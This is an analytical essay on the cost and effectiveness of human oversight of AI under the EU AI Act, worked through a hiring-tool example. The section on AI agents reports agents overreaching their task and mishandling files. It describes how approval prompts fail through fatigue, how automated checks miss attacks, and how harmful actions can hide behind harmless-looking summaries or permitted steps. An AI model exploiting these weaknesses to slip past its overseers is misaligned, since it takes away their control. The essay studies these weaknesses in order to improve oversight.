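Retrospective review, which means checking outputs after they have taken effect, is the easiest to staff because the employer can schedule it for a quiet week and needs nobody on standby. A random 5% sample of the applications would cost €32,000, the same as reading the alerts, but would catch only about 100 errors, at €320 each. The sample is more useful as a measurement, since it includes applications that raised no alert. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends random full-review audits for this reason, and warns that an AI system's errors, unlike one person's mistakes, tend to recur across many cases.

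Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) object in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that rare errors are hard to find in a sample and that people may find them too late to prevent the harm. They are right that rare errors are hard to find. If a serious fault affects 20 of the 200,000 applications, a random 1% sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

Alert-triggered intervention needs people who are free when an alert comes, so the employer has to pay for some idle time if it wants quick answers. Its 1,000 hours a year are less than one full-time post, but applications arrive in bursts as vacancies close. As *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out, the backlog keeps growing if cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. Waits get long well before that point. In the simplest queueing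 model, with one recruiter who can clear ten alerts an hour, an alert waits six minutes on average when five arrive per hour and 54 minutes when nine do.

The robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistance agents who answer requests from its cars but do not watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. With over 400,000 rides a week, this works out at less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including idle time. Outsiders cannot calculate the cost of each intervention, because Waymo and the six other self-driving companies covered by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

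The cost of continuous monitoring depends on hours rather than decisions:

yearly cost = seats × hours staffed × hourly wage

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about €280,000 at €32 an hour. It requires 5.5 to 7 full-time people, depending on the allowance for absence. *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (Human Progress) reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Continuous monitoring would make little sense for the ranking tool, because a wrong score does no harm until somebody acts on it.

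Social media companies leave most of their automated removals without human review. According to company figures in Drecksler (2026), *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of them. The same figures show 3,738 moderators for the region, compared with the 6,354 that Euronews (2024) reported for the first half of 2024. If a moderator spent 30 seconds (again an invented figure) on each unreviewed removal, TikTok would need about 1,300 more people, using the Norwegian allowance for absence. The AI Act does not list content moderation as a high-risk use, so Article 14 does not require TikTok to make these removals open to oversight.

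### Adding a second person

If the employer applied the two-person check for remote biometric identification to all its applications, the cost would double to €1.28 million. Two recruiters who each catch half of the errors, and whose mistakes are independent, would together catch 75%. The second recruiter would then catch 1,000 more errors, at €640 each. If both tend to overlook the same things, which seems likely when they look at the same screen, the second recruiter would catch far fewer additional errors.

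A second reader for the flagged applications alone costs another €32,000 and catches up to 600 more errors, for as little as €53 each. Giving the unflagged applications a first reading costs far more, at €760 per error caught.

Breast screening has used a two-person check for years. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that this double reading, the standard in many European programmes, finds more cancers but doubles the radiologists' workload. Settling disagreements between the readers takes further time. In Norway, the two readings take 6.5 person-years, meetings about doubtful cases take 2.9, and follow-up assessments of recalled women take 6.2, so a budget for the readings alone would cover less than half of the work.

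Extra work at these later stages can cancel out the time saved. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 3.3 person-years. If the share of women recalled also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, follow-up would take 4.6 more person-years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that later work offset only part of the saving. With AI as the second reader, people did 46.4% fewer readings at the first stage but 60.3% more when settling disagreements. The study counts each of these later readings as five ordinary ones, so total reader time fell by 32.1%.

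Hovda and colleagues do not consider removing both human readers, partly because they understand the AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. On that interpretation, Norway needs about 3.3 person-years of work a year to have one radiologist read every mammogram. They add that oversight under the Act still needs to be defined, and that the definition might one day allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

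### Experts are scarce

The formula assumes that an employer can hire as many capable reviewers as it likes at the going wage. Kretschmer and colleagues, who work in law and economics, doubt this. They argue that oversight may work well enough only when experts in the field do it, and that these experts are expensive because they could be doing more valuable work. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading, for example, could be examining a patient instead.

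Small teams have the most trouble staffing oversight. Norway's 16 breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist posts between them, and one centre has a single post. Euronews reported that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight who covered both Croatian and Serbian. Six people are barely enough to keep one moderator on duty around the clock, and TikTok cannot quickly train more Estonian speakers.

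Some companies may have made the shortage worse for themselves. McClune (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and now bring them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no pay figures, but it cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 companies will have rehired 30% of the employees they replaced with AI. If she is right about the rates, €32 an hour is too low for experienced reviewers.

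### Whether oversight pays for itself

McClune mainly argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. In the ranking example, full review saves money overall if an uncaught error costs more than €320 on average. For reading the alerts, the threshold is €27. Both thresholds would be higher if recruiters sometimes overruled correct scores.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how high the error rate must be for checking to be worthwhile. In one example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A deployer that hopes to stop checking must first pay for checks on 352 outputs, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the rate is below this threshold.

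Review can also cost more than it saves. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated an environmental AI system that passes doubtful cases to a person. Adding the reviewer cost slightly more than full automation when a missed case was cheap, but 78.4% less when a miss cost twenty times as much. Those results assume a perfect reviewer. With a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy was 91.3%, lower than the 92.7% the system achieved alone.

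Meta is trying to moderate content with fewer reviewers. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some of its moderation teams have shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and that employees say the AI often removes posts it should leave up. Meta replies that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Both accounts could be true, since a system that makes fewer mistakes than people still makes some, and fewer reviewers are left to correct them.

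The strongest figures in favour of McClune's view come from the American food programme. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Chohlas-Wood simulated combining statistical risk scores with AI flags that point reviewers to possible errors. This lowered the error rate to below 6% in 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that had been at or above it, and the reviews generally cost far less than the smallest penalty. With risk scores alone, the reviews typically cost about seven times as much.

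This evidence is limited because the AI flags are hypothetical and the reviewers are checking caseworkers' decisions rather than an AI's. The simulation assumes that the flags identify 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of the flags are correct.

The states have a reason to pay for review because a new law makes them pay part of the cost of their errors. Until now, the federal government has paid for all the benefits. The employer with the ranking tool has no such reason, since most of the harm from a wrong score falls on an applicant who never gets an interview and probably never learns why. The employer might well pay €27 to prevent such an error, but €320 is harder to justify to a finance department, even if the job was worth far more to the applicant.

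## When effective oversight is hard to achieve

The ranking example assumed that recruiters catch half of the errors they see. In several recent experiments, people did much worse than an employer would hope, but in one large field study they improved on the AI. The overseers in these studies differed in what they knew, what they could do about a bad output and how often they were asked to decide.

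### Four conditions for effectiveness

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition of effective oversight, which the Act leaves undefined. It starts from the purpose in Article 14(2), which is to reduce risk. On their account, an overseer is effective only if they have all of the following:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
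- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose that action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an employer cannot fairly blame a recruiter for a score that the recruiter had no way of knowing was wrong. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how effective oversight must be for a given use, which a court would have to decide.

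An overseer can lack causal power even with an override button on the screen. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give a person influence. The employer would create one if recruiters could move a candidate up the list but the hiring manager only ever looked at the original top ten. An overseer can also have a working control but too little time to use it. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode.

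An overseer's lack of knowledge is harder to spot. Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) concern what the overseer can know, but Sterz and colleagues point out that the paragraph never mentions the system's inputs. A recruiter who sees only a score and a few lines of explanation cannot tell that the tool failed to read the second page of a CV, and with four hundred applications to get through, has no time to check. Providers may also keep some of the necessary information secret.

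Even accurate information can mislead if it comes in the wrong order. People who see a score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. Making them think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce this effect, though they then like the system less. An employer could also hide the score until the recruiter has formed a view, but the tool would then save no reading time.

Self-control depends largely on attention. If the work is dull enough, a normal person's mind wanders, and Sterz and colleagues count the resulting oversight as ineffective. Automation bias adds to the problem, and it worsens as systems improve, because it is rational to attend to something else when the machine is nearly always right. If 2% of the scores are wrong, a recruiter checking them sees 49 correct scores for every wrong one. A long run without visible harm can then produce what psychologists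 call "learned carelessness".

Article 14 barely addresses the overseer's intentions. The Act's fines give companies a reason to care about effective oversight, but the individual overseer may have reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair list is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring a report after every override can also backfire, because an overseer who expects trouble explaining an override may leave a bad output alone.

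Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Only five are features of the system. The others, such as exhaustion, training and time pressure, depend on the overseer or the workplace. The provider has to make effective oversight possible even though it controls fewer than half of these factors.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, for 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025. The recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. For each of 58,765 vacancies, an AI tool first offered them a list of 100 candidates. They could choose from the list and then search for more, or skip it and rely on their own search.

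Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio:

ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

Both shares refer to all CVs online that month. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance of selection was 70% of a man's.

| How candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI tool's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the AI's list and searched | 0.813 |
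| Recruiter used the AI's list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates from the later search | 0.876 |

Recruiters clearly improved on the tool. In the fairest comparison, which covers only the vacancies for which recruiters used the list, the tool's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the recruiters' choices from the same lists had a ratio of 0.791. The result became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely. The ratio was 0.734 for the CVs they saw in passing, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted.

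Choosing from the AI's list still gave a less balanced result than ignoring it. The most balanced result came from the searches recruiters ran after seeing the list. Kaya and Bogers think the list improved those searches. That is possible, but recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start.

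The ratio also does not measure whether recruiters found better candidates, and it compares their candidates with everyone in the database rather than with qualified people. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers inferred gender from the first name for most CVs that did not state it.

Still, these recruiters came close to meeting the four conditions. They had the final say over whom to contact, they looked at 106 CVs per vacancy on average, and they could go beyond the AI's suggestions. Jobindex had also hidden names and photos from them. Recruiters who read only the top thirty applications on a ranked list have much less information for checking the ranking.

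### Bank and personnel staff who had a warning

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a controlled experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train AI tools that predicted who would do well. The "generic" tools used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" tools did not use either.

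Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without a tool, a third had a fair tool and a third had a generic one. Those with a tool saw its grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well. Those with a generic tool were also warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

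Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely overall to follow a discriminatory tool as a fair one. Without a tool, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with a fair tool and became a preference for men with a generic one. The fair tools did not reduce bias by nationality.

They also did not follow either kind blindly. Even when a tool graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. While they rejected a lot of useful advice, the tool's bias still affected their choices. Their own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about as strongly with a tool as without one.

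In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they represented their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when to override an AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. Recruiters, for example, cannot learn from their mistakes if they never hear what happened to the applicants they rejected.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it gave overseers little chance to do well. They saw the same six facts about each applicant as the tool did, so they had almost nothing to add except their own preferences. The Danish recruiters, by contrast, could read a whole CV and look for other candidates. The stakes in the experiment were also small, as personnel staff earned an average of about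 €6 and bank staff about €4.40.

### Doctors with AI training

Training is the obvious remedy for automation bias, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to trained people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

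Doctors offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, so some in the second group never saw the errors.

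The harm in the affected cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the flawed recommendations did no damage in the other three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points in the cases with errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps, but a large problem remained after every participant had received 20 hours of it. Few employers are likely to give recruiters that much training.

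*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the display helped. In the study, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, three of which were again wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to considerable.

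Like the alerts in the ranking tool, the traffic light shows people where to look, but it also makes the overseer depend on other AI systems. If those systems miss the same errors as the first system, a green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor less careful than no light at all.

### Checklists and experiments

These results make it hard for a market surveillance authority to decide whether a provider has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares having an auditor go through a checklist with measuring how well real overseers perform.

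A checklist turns Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and has been told about the tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can check these from documents and a demonstration, so the method is cheap and predictable. But the AI led both the doctors in Pakistan and the professionals with a generic tool to make worse decisions, even though the doctors would probably have passed the item on training and the professionals had been warned about the tool's bias.

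Longer checklists would not necessarily solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items endlessly, for example on the overseer's skills or maximum shift length, and that nobody knows how often an auditor should repeat the check. If the items are vague, a company can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

An experiment measures directly whether oversight works. Overseers work with the system for a set time, and testers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right decisions to override. Testers can also compare designs, such as different explanations of a score. The "forced error" mode in the Spanish guide is a simple version of such an experiment.

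The cost depends on how precise the answer has to be. If overseers catch a share p of errors, and the tester wants to know that share to within a margin d, the number of errors the test must contain is roughly

errors needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a share near one half and a margin of five percentage points, this comes to 385 errors. If 2% of the ranking tool's scores are wrong, recruiters would have to review about 19,250 applications to encounter that many errors, which would cost about €62,000 at the earlier rate of €3.20 per review. If a tester instead planted errors in half of the applications, recruiters would have to review only 770, for about €2,500. But recruiters who find a mistake in every second application stay more alert than those who find one in every fiftieth, so the cheaper test would probably overstate how well oversight works in practice.

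Both sums are too low, because they leave out the specialists who design and interpret the test and because decisions by the same person are not independent. Comparing designs takes even more people. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of four approval screens for AI systems with 80 unpaid volunteers, only 20 per screen, who made 12 decisions each. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not hold in another, and that a company may have to test again after a software update or a change of staff.

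For some risks there is no agreed right answer to test against. Testers can plant a wrong diagnosis, but fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* whether an employer's overseer would be bound by the provider's idea of fair hiring. Testers cannot show that the AI misled an overseer without knowing what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias for now. Testers could partly avoid the problem by using pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, but this would cover only one kind of unfairness.

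Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the result is unclear. This seems sensible for small firms, which they expect to suffer most from the uncertainty. The firm with the ranking tool could run one good experiment on its interface and share the results with all its customers. Each employer would then need a smaller test of its own staff and working conditions.

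In a policy brief written while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Walter (2023) argued that companies should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in that particular case. Article 14 does not require such proof, although the draft European standard has clauses on testing for bias.

### AI agents and Article 14(4)

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often with tools such as email, a browser or a company's files. Suppose the small firm turns its ranking tool into an agent that reads applications, asks candidates for missing documents, books interviews and sends rejections. The agent would still be high-risk because it is used in recruitment. Article 14 does not apply to many other agents, including most that write software, because they are not high-risk. But the best data on how people supervise agents come from software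 development.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish over agents. It assumes that an overseer can follow the system's actions in real time and that someone can halt or reverse them. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for this, especially when several interact, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

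They also doubt that two familiar safeguards would work. An emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events is useful only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Returning a system to an earlier state requires a safe state, which may not exist. For example, once the recruitment agent has sent a rejection, the employer can apologise, but the candidate may already have taken another job.

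The objection to emergency switches is the weaker of the two, because it applies only to automatic triggers. Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop button or something similar, and a person can press one without having listed the reasons beforehand. But they have to notice the problem in time, and stopping may not be safe. If a recruiter halts the agent after it has rejected 200 of 400 applicants, the employer has treated the two halves differently and has to work out which rejections were sound.

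Requiring an agent to ask before it acts moves the difficulty to the person who has to approve. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a good approver must judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the whole plan and earlier actions, and foresee unintended results. Current interfaces do not support that much mental work. A request may also look harmless on its own but be part of a harmful sequence. For example, an agent might have permission to read applicants' medical certificates and to email hiring managers, and cause harm only by doing one after the other.

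### What people do when agents ask for approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running commands that might do damage, and they approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

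Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task, and at one point replaced an ordinary request to run a command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so real developers may be more careful. But the planted command was rare, as dangerous commands are in real work, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

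Many users avoid approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but can authorise any code inside the script.

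Among other responses, companies can limit in advance what an agent may do, so that nobody has to approve each action. How well this works depends on who sets the limits. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one by one let through 40.3% of those that went beyond the agent's task. People who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach. That estimate comes from an initial sample with only 16 rule-writers, but the main analysis gave a similar result.

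Similarly, data from Anthropic show that nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules in practice allowed any command. Limits set by the provider are harder to undo by accident. The small firm could, for example, give its recruitment agent no way to send a rejection.

Another approach is to ask for approval only when the decision matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks. Microsoft likewise argues for sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person.

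*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, a system that refers more actions to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers fewer, because each request uses up attention. Anthropic's data suggest that people take larger decisions more seriously. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections will have been about taste or efficiency rather than safety, but the users seem to have read the plans.

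Automated checks can do most of the routine oversight work. In Claude Code, an automated check blocks risky actions, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, and after improvements the check still missed 7% of them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

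Such a check cannot replace the human overseers that Article 14 requires, but it could leave them few enough decisions to think about each one. It also creates a new weakness if overseers see only what the check passes on. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

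### How far proportionality and design help

Some critics think that the law asks for something people cannot do. Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that oversight is useful only against faults that recur systematically, and only if somebody detects the pattern. Sterz and colleagues note the irony, which also troubles other critics, that companies often adopt AI to improve on human judgement and then ask the same humans to correct it. They nevertheless warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what would make it effective.

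Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that Article 14 does not require overseers to catch every error. It requires a system that people can oversee, with proportionate measures. A provider that builds a good interface and tests it on real users has a defensible case even if a recruiter sometimes misses a bad score.

But proportionality helps least where oversight is hardest. A fast agent with wide permissions poses more risk and has more autonomy, so it needs stronger measures, which people are less able to carry out. Article 14 makes technical feasibility a condition only for measures that the provider builds in. If those are not feasible, the provider still has to find measures that the deployer can carry out. The draft European standard has a clause on infeasible oversight, but Article 14 contains no general exception for systems that people cannot oversee.

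Good design is therefore the better answer, and it often means giving the system less freedom. The recruitment agent could hold all rejections until a vacancy closes and present them to a recruiter as one decision, with a sample of full applications to read. This would slow it down, and Gardhouse and colleagues are right that effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works alone. That seems acceptable in hiring, because a rejection letter can wait a day. But an agent that helps keep an electricity grid stable may have to act within seconds. Its provider would have to rely mostly on limits fixed in advance, and would find it much harder to show that the person watching could still prevent harm.

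## What overseers need to know and what providers keep secret

Overseers often lack information that somebody else has. For the ranking tool, the small firm knows how it told the model to score applications, and the model company knows how it trained the model. Both have competitors who would like this information. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on credit scores, repeats the three conditions that make information a trade secret under EU law. It must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

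### What helps a recruiter and what helps a competitor

The table rates eight kinds of information by what a recruiter could do with each and how much the provider could lose if it leaked. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Information | Help to the recruiter | Harm to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and known limits | High | Low |
| Error rates by group | High | Low, mostly lost sales |
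| Confidence score for each output | High if accurate | Low |
| Reasons for one output | Moderate to high | Low for one, higher for thousands |
| Scoring instructions given to the model | Moderate to high | High |
| Training data | Low for one decision, higher for finding patterns | High |
| Model design | Low | High |
| Source code and model weights | Very low | Very high |

Known limits are at the top because a recruiter can act on them immediately. For example, if the tool cannot read scanned CVs, the recruiter can read them instead.

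Knowing a tool's error rate for each group can save an employer a lot of money. Suppose that a tenth of the employer's 200,000 applications are in Polish, and that the tool gets 6.5% of those wrong but only 1.5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 2%. Reviewing every Polish application would cost €64,000 at €3.20 each. Recruiters who catch half of the errors they see would find 650, at a cost of about €98 per error found, compared with €320 if they reviewed all the applications. The employer needs only the two groups' error rates to do this, and neither would help a competitor build a better tool.

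A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the scores that the tool marks as 90% certain should be right. Otherwise the recruiter will check the wrong applications.

Giving overseers the reasons for a single output may help them less than one would expect. In the experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, bank and personnel staff saw how much each characteristic had contributed to a grade, but still followed the discriminatory tools as often as the fair ones.

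Source code is at the bottom because few recruiters could read it, and because the ranking tool's code, which sends text to a model and formats the answer, would explain little. The tool's rankings depend on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and on the instructions the small firm sends with each application.

The conflict is strongest over those instructions. A recruiter who saw a line telling the model to prefer an unbroken work history would know immediately why women with career breaks rank low. But a competitor could copy the line in seconds, and such text may be most of what the small firm has to sell. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, a legal commentary, lists prompts and instructions among the assets best suited to trade secrecy, along with model weights, training methods and safety guardrails. The firm could compromise by telling employers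 which criteria the tool applies and roughly how much each counts, without revealing the wording.

It is harder to decide whether overseers need to see the training data. A recruiter reviewing one application has no use for it, but a specialist investigating why the tool marks down a whole group might need it.

For most of the other rows, the conflict is overstated. Some of the information helps the recruiter, and disclosing it would do the provider little harm. The provider has good reason to hide the rest, but the recruiter does not need it.

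### What Article 13 makes providers tell deployers

The law follows much the same line. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must always include:

- the provider's identity and contact details
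- the system's intended purpose
- its tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output
- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates

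If the provider has planned changes to the system in advance, it must describe those as well.

Other requirements are qualified. "Where applicable", providers must describe the system's ability to explain its output and give information that helps deployers interpret it. "When appropriate", they must report performance for specific groups of people and give specifications for input data or information about the training data. "Where relevant", they must describe how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs.

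The qualification on performance by group is the weakest of these from an overseer's point of view. A provider that never measured error rates by gender or language might argue that reporting them was not appropriate. That argument would be hard to defend for a hiring tool, because discrimination is the main risk oversight is supposed to reduce. But the employer may find out that the figures are missing only after buying the tool.

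Source code, model weights and model design are not on the list, so a provider can comply without revealing them. But Article 13 has no trade-secret exception of its own. Margoni and King point out in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosure as lawful where EU law requires it. On that reading, the small firm could not withhold its accuracy figures by calling them a trade secret.

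According to Recital 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, the aim is for deployers to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. The instructions can explain only the system in general. A recruiter might learn from them that the tool is less reliable for Polish applications, but not that the score in 212th place is wrong. The recruiter depends on what the screen shows to spot that error. The instructions also go to the employer, which may file them without showing them to its recruiters.

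Errors in the instructions can spread to other documents. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that deployers must use the Article 13 information in any data protection impact assessment they have to carry out. If the small firm leaves out a known weakness, the employer's assessment will probably miss it too.

### What Article 25 requires along the supply chain

The small firm can pass on only what it knows about the model, which it did not build. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify by written agreement "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of things a supplier may supply, so the model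 company clearly has to make such an agreement. The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, even openly released ones.

Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the consolidated text, includes a point (da) in Article 99(4) that sets the same maximum fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) as for breaches of Articles 16 and 26.

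Under paragraph 5, paragraphs 2 and 3 are "without prejudice to the need to observe and ..." trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property rights. The choice of paragraphs may be a drafting mistake. Paragraph 3 sets out when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and does not require anyone to share information, while paragraph 4, which does require sharing, is not listed.

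The model company can still protect its secrets, because paragraph 4 covers only "necessary" information and the company can negotiate confidentiality terms in the same agreement. Margoni and King also describe a parallel duty in Article 53(1)(b), which requires makers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on those models the information they need. Under Article 53(7), this sharing must not compromise trade secrets.

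Paragraph 2, which paragraph 5 does mention, applies when another company becomes the provider. An employer might, for example, buy a general office assistant and turn it into a tool for ranking applicants. The assistant's maker must then cooperate with the employer. Since the amendment, paragraph 2 has specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. But the maker has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in its terms of sale could be enough to do that.

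For the ranking tool, paragraph 4 is likely to be weaker in practice than its wording suggests. A model company with thousands of customers will probably offer the small firm standard terms. If those terms leave out something necessary, both companies may be in breach, but the small firm will hesitate to take legal action against a supplier it cannot easily replace. The firm's needs are fairly modest, and meeting them would not reveal how the model works. It needs notice before the model changes, information about known weaknesses by language, and time to test a new version before the old one is withdrawn.

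### A phone contract for €10 a month

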